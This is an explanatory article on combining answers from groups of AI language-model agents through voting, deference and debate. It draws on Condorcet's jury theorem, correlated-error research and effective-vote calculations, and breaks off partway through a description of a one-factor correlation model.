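# Voting, deference and deliberation in groups of AI agents: which to use, and when

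## The problem of getting one answer from several agents

Developers of AI systems often ask several agents the same question and then need a single answer. An agent here is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, sometimes equipped with tools such as web search. Agents that answer the same question form an ensemble, whether they are different models or repeated runs of one model. An agent's competence is its probability of answering a given kind of question correctly. When the agents disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing an answer, and a poor rule can reject a correct answer that one of them gave.

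Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. On questions of this kind, agent A is right 90% of the time, and agents B, C, D and E are each right 60% of the time. A answers yes and the other four answer no, so a majority vote gives no. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve language models on medical questions, describes how several weaker models can outvote a stronger one on any question where they disagree with it. But the four agents' answers are also evidence, since each agent does better than chance. If the five make their errors independently, A is more likely to be right than the other four, though by a narrower margin than the gap between 90% and 60% suggests.

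The example also assumes that somebody knows the 90 and the 60. In a working system, the builder has to estimate these figures from past questions, or the agents have to infer them from each other's answers.

### Four procedures

In a plain vote, each agent's answer counts once. A majority vote yields the answer that more than half the agents gave, and a plurality vote yields the answer that more agents gave than any other. With five agents and two possible answers, the two rules give the same result. But if the five are asked to name a city and answer Paris, Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille, a plurality vote yields Paris and a majority vote yields no answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) distinguish the two rules, and under their majority rule an ensemble of five abstains unless at least three members agree.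 Many other papers call both rules "majority vote". *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), uses the phrase for choosing the most common answer.

A weighted vote multiplies each agent's answer by a number before counting. If B, C, D and E count for one each, A's yes wins when A counts for more than four. The hard part is choosing the numbers. They can come from an agent's past accuracy, the confidence it reports, or how steadily it keeps to its answer over several rounds. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes a system whose designers compared equal votes, votes weighted by reported confidence, and votes weighted by reported confidence corrected for the models' overconfidence.

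Deference means adopting another agent's answer in place of one's own. An agent that estimates a length at 40 metres and then reads a colleague's estimate of 60 defers if it now answers 60. If it answers 50, it has averaged. A yes-or-no question has no halfway point, so in the running example deference means that the group answers yes because A does. A designer can also impose deference, either by always using A's answer or by choosing which agent's answer to use for each question, which is called routing. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, use the voting theorists' word "dictatorial" for systems in which one agent decides. Their "blind" dictator is an arbitrary agent whose ballot becomes the decision without consultation, while an "informed" dictator reads the other ballots before making its own decision.

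In deliberation, all the agents read each other's answers, and usually the reasons for them, and may revise their own before the group gives its answer. Much of the literature calls this debate, although the agents need not argue for opposite sides. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a word problem about the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two copies of a model first answer alone, one giving 225 and the other the correct total, 595. Each copy then receives the other's full solution and is asked to update its answer. The first copy adopts the correct number of rubies, 140, but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

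Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure in symbols. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to question $x$. In each later round $t$ it produces

$$y_{i,t} = D(x;\, R_{i,t}),$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the set of previous-round answers the agent can see, its own included, and $D$ stands for one round of debate. After $T$ rounds a voting function $V$ turns the last answers $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$ of the $N$ agents into one. With $T = 0$ nobody reads anything, and what remains is a plain vote.

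So deliberation still needs a rule for settling on one answer, and real systems combine the procedures. Motger and colleagues found 97 debate designs that specify how the final answer is reached. Of these, 46.4% use a majority vote and 5.2% a weighted vote. In 20.6% the agents talk until they all agree, and in 13.4% a judge, usually another model, decides based on the arguments. The rest score or average the answers. Tillmann describes a hybrid that accepts a unanimous answer if the agents reach one and otherwise uses a judge or a vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the discussion set-up fixed and tests seven decision rules, of which three are thresholds of agreement and four are kinds of ballot.

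In the running example, the number of agents A has to persuade depends on how the discussion ends. If the five agents talk and then vote, A's answer wins only if A persuades at least two of the other four. If the decision must be unanimous, A has to persuade all four. If a judge decides, A's answer could win even if none of the others have changed their minds.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a group has done well depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the five agents answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets exactly as many right as its competence predicts. This table shows an invented pattern of right (✓) and wrong (✗) answers.

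| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Plain vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 9 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
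| 10 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total right | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The average member gets 6.6 questions right, which is what a user could expect from picking an agent at random each time. The vote gets eight right, one fewer than A, the best member, meaning the agent with the highest accuracy over the whole set. The other four agents outvote A on question 10, where A is wrong, and on questions 8 and 9, where A is right. The third yardstick is the at-least-one-correct bound, the share of questions that at least one agent gets right, which here is ten out of ten.

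*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) takes its names for the first two standards from research on human teams. A group shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it matches or exceeds its best. The paper measures the shortfall from the best member as a fraction of that member's score, which for the table is (9 − 8)/9, or about 11%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) instead defines gain as the vote's accuracy minus the best member's, which here is minus ten percentage points. The same eight right answers therefore count as a success in a paper that compares the group with its average member and as a failure in one that compares it with its best. Kim argues for the stricter test on the grounds that if a group cannot outperform its strongest member, accuracy gives no reason to run the others.

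However, using the best member as the standard relies on hindsight. A builder can find out which agent is best only by marking all the agents' answers to an earlier set of questions, and the top scorer on that set may owe part of its lead to luck. Kim adds a separate analysis for the case where nobody knows the strongest member in advance.

Several papers call the at-least-one-correct bound the "oracle", after an imaginary selector that always picks a correct agent if there is one. Pappu and colleagues define it as the score a team would get if it identified and followed an agent with the correct answer on every problem. That agent changes from problem to problem, since a weaker model sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) calls the gap between the best single model and the bound the "selector opportunity". In the table, this gap is one question in ten.

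That distance can look more promising than it is, especially when there are few possible answers. If the agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be right. Five tossed coins are all wrong only once in 32 times, so their bound is about 97%, but no selector could make use of it. If the five agents in the running example make independent errors, their bound is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4⁴, or 99.7%.

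The bound also applies only to selection. Agents that deliberate can arrive at an answer that none of them gave at the start. Du and colleagues show two agents working out 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18. Their first answers are 269 and 369, so no vote over them, however weighted, could have produced the correct answer, 275. After reading each other's work, both agents give 275.

### Right answers and preferences

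All three yardsticks assume there is a right answer that someone outside the ensemble can check. Suppose instead that the five agents act for five people choosing where to hold a meeting, and A wants Lisbon while the other four want Oslo. The 90% figure then has nothing to measure, and "most accurate" has no clear meaning. One can still ask whether a procedure treats the five fairly or considers how strongly each of them feels.

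Questions of that sort belong to social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. These conditions concern how the collective ranking relates to the individual ones, so one rule may still pick the correct answer more often than another on a given set of questions. Tillmann treats the agents' answers as preferences and infers that no optimal decision procedure exists for groups of language models, which goes too far for questions with a right answer. An experimenter can count how often each rule picks that answer, and Tillmann too resorts to test scores to compare procedures.

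Some tasks that seem like matters of opinion can be scored against an answer key. Pappu and colleagues ask teams to rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. NASA has provided an expert ranking, so they can add up how far each item is from its correct position. Open-ended writing and legal argument have no such key, and Motger and colleagues note that studies of these tasks rely on weaker substitutes, often another model's verdict.

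Even when an examiner can check an answer, the agents may not be able to prove it to each other. The agent that found 595 gems could lay out the sum for its colleague to follow, but an agent that remembers an obscure date can do little except repeat it. Demonstrability is the degree to which an agent with the right answer can show the others that it is right, and it varies a great deal among questions that have a correct answer.

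### One model many times, or several models

A language model can give different replies to the same question because it assigns probabilities to possible next words and can draw from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw the less probable words. Ten runs on one question can therefore produce ten lines of reasoning and several different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, call a vote over such runs a "self-ensemble", to distinguish it from an ensemble of separately trained models.

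Repeated samples from one model under the same prompt are all equally competent. One may score higher than the rest over a set of questions, but only by luck, so the best member is no more competent than the average member and there is no expert to defer to. The running example therefore needs agents that differ in their training, information or tools.

Many debate systems fall between these cases. Motger and colleagues found that 81.5% of debate designs use copies of one model and 27.8% mix models, with some studies doing both. Designers often instruct the copies to take on different personas, such as a panel of specialists. Kaesberg and colleagues, for example, use three expert personas per discussion, all played by the same Llama 3 model. Personas can change what each copy pays attention to without adding knowledge that the model lacks. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also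 notes that repeated samples can run in parallel without seeing one another, while each round of a debate has to wait for the one before.

### From sampling to debate

Voting over repeated samples came first. In March 2022 Wang and colleagues, at Google, proposed it as a replacement for the usual practice of taking the answer from a single chain of reasoning. They drew 40 chains per question, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent answer. They reasoned that correct chains, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method works only where answers come from a fixed set, since otherwise there is nothing to count. Debate among models followed in May 2023, when Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google DeepMind, released the first version of their paper. They were inspired by Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simpler parts.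 They mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion, and they also tried pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard. The idea spread quickly. Motger and colleagues' review includes 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended that July. Choi and colleagues (2025) and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) both questioned whether the discussion was worthwhile.

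## Simple majority voting

The main argument for a plain vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that voters make their errors independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group becomes very large (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

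For an odd number $N$ of voters, that probability is

$$P_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right. With five agents that are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. The chance that exactly four are right is 0.259, and the chance that all five are right is 0.078. The sum is 0.683, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%.

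List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate how often the majority is right in larger groups. At a competence of 0.6, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 voters, 92.6% with 51 and 97.9% with 101. At 0.51, even 1,001 voters reach only 73.7%. Below 0.5 the theorem works in reverse, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Five agents at 0.4 produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

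The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, split three to two, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single agent, because two of the three winning votes cancel the two against. If all five agree, they are right 88% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the split is eight to six.

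Disagreement is normal even in a reliable panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A user who treats disagreement as a sign of error will often distrust a correct answer.

The premise of equal competence matters too. In the earlier example, agent A is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right 78.6% of the time. This is well above the accuracy of B, C, D or E alone, but adding them to A would make the system much less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if each new voter is sufficiently less competent than the existing ones, the majority's accuracy can fall towards 50% as the group grows.

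### More than two answers

Most questions that people put to language models have more than two possible answers, so an agent may be right less than half the time on a question and still be more likely to give the correct answer than any other. Suppose each voter independently picks one of $k$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and the correct option has the highest probability. List and Goodin proved that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win a plurality vote, and that its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

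If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the law of large numbers implies that the shares in a very large vote will be close to those figures, so the correct option will win. In a small vote, chance can easily put a wrong option ahead. List and Goodin calculate that with 11 voters the correct option wins outright only 41.0% of the time, barely more often than a single voter chooses it. This rises to 60.5% with 51 voters and 96.5% with 1,001. With five options at 35%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, the correct option wins 88.3% of the time with only 51 voters because, though less popular, it has a much larger lead over the runner-up.

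Whether the correct answer wins a plurality vote therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If an agent says Paris, the correct answer, 40% of the time, Paris will win a vote among enough copies of it when the errors are spread over ten other cities, but will lose when the agent says Lyon 45% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports one log of model attempts in which the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%, so the correct answer had no majority on most of the problems that a plurality vote could win.

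### Why an average score misleads

The $p$ in these formulas is an agent's chance of being right on the question at hand. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so using it as $p$ in the binomial formula can give a badly wrong forecast.

Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Each scores 60% overall, the same as agents that are right 60% of the time on every question. On the easier half, a vote of five is right 99.1% of the time. On the harder half, the most likely answer is the wrong one, so the vote lowers accuracy from 30% to 16.3%. Overall, the vote is right 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone. This table compares the two kinds of agent on yes-or-no questions.

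| Number of voters | 60% on every question | 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 53.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% |

As the number of voters grows, a vote settles on the group's most common answer to each question, right or wrong, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common value in a set. Voting removes the effect of random variation between answers, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes more often than not.

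Accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs sets of yes-or-no questions on which the average accuracy of a single vote is exactly 75%. Depending on how difficulty varies across the questions, more votes can leave accuracy unchanged, lower it, or lower it and then raise it again. It stays flat, for example, if a model always answers three quarters of the questions correctly and always misses the rest. It can fall and then recover because voting settles a question quickly when one answer is much more likely than the other, and slowly when the two are close. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the majority is soon almost always wrong, but at 52% it takes hundreds of votes to improve accuracy much.

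There is also evidence that voting can lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models were less accurate on most of the hard science problems when they took a majority vote over 64 samples than when they used a single sample.

### Independence against competence

The mixture of easy and hard questions is a simple case of an objection to the theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that one can defend either the independence assumption or the competence assumption, but almost never both at once.

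Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. A misleading witness, for example, misleads many jurors at once. If two of the agents in the table were independent across the whole set of questions, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of it. Instead, both are right on 81% of the easier half and 9% of the harder half, which averages 45%. Their results are correlated, even though neither agent influences the other, because the same questions are harder for both.

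Considering one question at a time removes this correlation, because once we know the question is hard, one agent's mistake is no further evidence that the next agent will make one. But the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, then fails on some questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Jurors who get most trials right will usually get this one wrong, even if they vote independently.

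If both premises held, a large enough group would practically never be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this so implausible that they doubt the premises. Voters can only respond to the evidence they have, and adding voters does not make misleading evidence less misleading. They allow one possible exception, in which every voter produces fresh evidence, as when each of many doctors runs a separate test on the same patient. Even then, something about the patient's body might spoil all the tests. Repeated samples of a model that answers from memory do not produce fresh evidence, since they all draw on the same training.

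They propose a weaker premise, called "tendency to competence". Voters may do worse than chance on some questions, but their accuracy must be above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. If the voters are also independent on each question, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the voters beat chance, plus half the share on which they exactly match it. Agents that are right 70% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest meet the condition. One such agent scores 54%, a vote of five scores 57%, and no vote of any size exceeds 60%.

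The agents in the table fail the condition because their competence is 30% on half the questions and 70% on none. The revised theorem therefore does not apply to them, and voting makes them less accurate. A builder has to measure whether real models meet the condition on a given set of questions.

Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the competence premise by observing that a voter who knew it was systematically wrong could reverse its judgments. This works for a voter who is wrong about everything, but a model that is wrong on only some questions would have to recognise which ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two ways of doing so from a few samples, using either the share of samples that agree or the model's uncertainty about each successive word. Neither could identify the problems on which voting would help.

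### Copies of thirteen models

A language model can answer the same question dozens of times, so researchers can measure how often it gets that question right, which they can't do for a jury because a trial happens only once. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this to test the theory in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (September 2026). The title borrows terms from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a disjunctive task one correct member is enough, and in a compensatory task members' errors can cancel out. The study used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 3 and 20 billion parameters. Teams of up to 30 copies of the same model answered five sets of questions with definite answers: GSM8K (school arithmetic), GSM-Hard (the same problems with larger numbers), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Hard (knowledge of many subjects) and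 ARC-Challenge (school science).

The figures below are averages over the 13 models, before any agent has seen another's answer.

| Question set | One agent | Plurality vote of 30 | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

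Adding agents raises the share of problems that at least one agent answers correctly by 5 to 20 points, but barely changes the accuracy of the majority vote. On GSM8K, a vote among 30 agents is no more accurate than a single agent, even though at least one of the 30 answers is correct on a further fifth of the problems.

To find out why, Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each model gives each answer to each question, then simulated teams by drawing answers at random in those proportions. Across 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the simulated votes differed from the real ones by less than half a percentage point on average. In the simulation, an unlimited number of copies would be only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a single agent, depending on the question set.

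They explain the small gain by how unevenly a model's successes are spread over the questions. Let $p_k$ be the model's chance of being right on question $k$ and $\bar{p}$ the average of these chances. The correlation between two copies' successes across the whole set is then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and the others wrong. For questions with two possible answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that voting can change accuracy by at most $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-\rho)$, where $\bar{p}$ is the model's average accuracy. Their models had an average $\rho$ of 0.78, which would limit the change to about 11 points at 60% accuracy. The actual changes were, on average, a fifth of the limit or less.

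Making the copies more varied barely improved the vote's accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model from 0.2 to 1.0. On GSM-Hard, 30 copies then gave an average of 13 different answers per problem, up from 3.3. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 13.5% to 22.8%, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 10% to 11%, and most of the new answers were wrong.

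However, the flat results in the table are due in large part to the prompt, which told the models to give the final answer first and a short explanation afterwards. Most of them therefore had to commit to an answer before doing any working, which helps explain the low accuracy of 34% on school arithmetic. In one example, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers that a man must burn 6 logs to keep his pipes from freezing, then works out the correct number, 4, in its explanation.

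Two of the 13 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt. Using 30 votes added 7.2 and 2.8 points for these two, while the other models' results changed by at most one point in either direction. This fits Wang and colleagues' success with voting over chains of reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič accept that the size of the ceiling they measured is specific to answer-first prompting. The mechanism is more general, since their simulation predicted the results of both kinds of model.

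Stronger models that reason first may also gain little from voting simply because they usually give the same answer each time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question on the entrance test for American law schools. On 1,037 older questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none wrong, a gain of under two percentage points. On a separate test of 77 questions, the leading models of 2025 gave the same answer all five times on more than 90% of questions. A small 7-billion-parameter model gained more, almost four points on the older questions, but voting turned 58 of its right answers into wrong ones while correcting 98. The models that gained most from voting in this comparison were the less consistent ones, and they were also much less accurate than GPT-5 was without a vote.

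Fortuna and Bertalanič also held votes among five different models. They chose the best combination on half the questions and tested it on the other half, where it scored 83.2%. That was 22 points above its members' average, but its best member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone. A vote among five weaker models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 7.8 points above its members' average and 2.5 points below its best member.

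### Averaging estimates

When the answer is a quantity, agents rarely give the same figure, so the natural equivalent of a vote is an average. The classic example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox, reported by Francis Galton in 1907. The guesses varied widely, but their median, or middle value, was within 0.8% of the true weight.

Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. Dietrich and Spiekermann's encyclopedia entry gives the corresponding theorem. If the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean converges on the true value as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the third condition, unbiasedness, both essential and suspicious.

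To see what happens without it, write agent $i$'s error on question $k$ as $b_k + \varepsilon_{k,i}$. The bias $b_k$ is the error that the model makes on average on that question, and $\varepsilon_{k,i}$ is the random scatter of one estimate around that average, with variance $\sigma_k^2$. Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the variance by $N$ and leaves the bias as it was. Over a set of questions, the mean squared error is therefore

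$$\mathrm{MSE}(N) = \mathbb{E}_k[b_k^2] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_k[\sigma_k^2]}{N}.$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the two parts on 529 questions that ask for a rough order of magnitude, using ten of their models. They counted errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. Bias made up about 87% of the squared error. If one agent's squared error is 100, 87 of that is bias. Using five copies of the agent lowers the total to 89.6, and no number of copies can lower it below 87.

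In the experiment, going from one agent to five reduced the average size of the error by only about 6%. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer rose from 31.6% with one agent to 33.4% with 30. At least one of the 30 agents was that close on 57.3% of the questions, but averaging doesn't identify which one.

Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B were asked how far the people of Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. All five multiplied the population by the length of an arm span, which is a sound method. Four of them then reported a figure about ten times smaller than their working gave, and the average of the five answers was ten times too low.

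Some reference answers are plainly absurd, and on 144 of the 529 questions the reference answer differs from the models' median estimate by a factor of more than a thousand. Excluding those 144 questions raises all the scores, but bias still accounts for 82% of the squared error.

A model can also appear unbiased across a set of questions while being biased on each one. Qwen3-8B's errors averaged almost exactly zero because it overestimated on about as many questions as it underestimated. But on any one question, its copies tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their answers reduced the error by only about 2%.

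Averaging the estimates of different models helped much more. The five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had lost to their best member when they voted, but their average estimate beat it, with an error of 1.45 powers of ten against 1.80 for the best member and 1.95 for the typical one. Averaging can do this because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low, while wrong answers in a vote cannot combine into a right one. But on 31.5% of the questions, all ten models erred in the same direction, so no average of their estimates could reach the reference value. The share was 19.1% when questions with doubtful reference answers were excluded.

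## Shared errors and the limits of a vote

Different models, like copies of one model, often get the same questions wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 providers. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A vote among all 15 scored only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

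Shared errors only partly explain why voting did not beat the best model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%. It lost to the best model partly because Gemini's vote counted the same as that of Cohere's Command R, which scored 57.7%. The 98.4% is also weak evidence of knowledge, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

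### How agents come to err together

Repeated samples of one model share everything except the random draw of words, so a question that misleads one copy tends to mislead the rest. Separately trained models also have much in common, including large amounts of training text and similar training methods. Some questions have a wrong answer that tempts almost any reader. Discussion can also add shared errors.

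Shared errors harm a plurality vote most when the agents also choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has disclosed a connection.

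Pairs from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often than other pairs. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One possible reason is that the questions strong models still miss are unusually misleading or defective. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed the same five questions. One referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. The correct answer to the other two was a "both" or "none" option.

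### The effective number of votes

Score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the correlation between two agents' scores. It is 0 if one agent's error makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if the two always err on the same questions. Suppose $N$ agents have the same accuracy $p$ and every pair has the same correlation. The share of agents that are right then varies from question to question with variance

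$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr].$$

For $n$ independent agents, the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose vote share would fluctuate just as much:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

This formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent votes. Adding agents raises the figure towards $1/r$, which here is 2, but never beyond it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an average correlation of 0.78 between copies of the same model, so 30 copies count as about 1.3 independent votes.

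In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to models used as judges of other models' work, a common practice among developers. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar data sets, the majority scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best single judge.

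The sample had equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

### Following a common leader

The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but how often the majority is right also depends on how the shared errors arise. In a model from Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter adopts the choice of a non-voting opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges alone. For AI agents, the leader might stand for a web page that they all retrieve.

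*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if each voter follows the leader with probability $\pi$, and the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is $\pi^2$. Two votes are linked only if both voters follow the leader, which happens with probability $\pi \times \pi$. If each voter follows the leader 70% of the time, the correlation is 0.49, and nine voters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent voters.

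Suppose the question is yes-or-no and everyone's competence is 80%. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging alone and correctly, which has probability $(1-\pi) \times 0.8$. If $\pi$ is below 0.375, this probability is above one half, so a very large group is almost always right even when the leader is wrong. If $\pi$ is above 0.375, a very large group repeats the leader's mistakes and is right 80% of the time, the same as one voter alone. For voters who are right 60% of the time, the threshold for $\pi$ falls to one in six.

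Karge gives a condition that also covers more than two options. If the voters' own judgements favour the correct option over every other by a margin of at least $\Delta$, a large group is reliable whenever $\pi < \Delta/(1+\Delta)$. With 80% competence on a yes-or-no question, $\Delta$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the threshold for $\pi$ is again 0.375.

### Li and Hai's one-factor model

A voter in the leader model either copies the leader completely or ignores it. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use a smoother model, which banks also use to estimate how many loans will fail together. A committee approves or rejects proposals, such as changes to a program, and each proposal is either good or bad. For good proposals, where approving is right and each agent is right with probability $p$, the model produces the votes in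 four steps.

1. For each proposal, draw a number $W$ from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $W$ stands for whatever about the proposal pushes all the agents towards a mistake.
2. For each agent $i$, draw a separate number $\varepsilon_i$ from the same distribution.
3. Combine them into a score, $Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1.
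4. The agent is right if $Z_i \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function.

The weights in the third step keep $Z_i$ standard normal, so each agent is right with probability $p$ whatever $\rho$ is. But a larger $\rho$ gives the shared part more weight, so the agents are wrong together more often.

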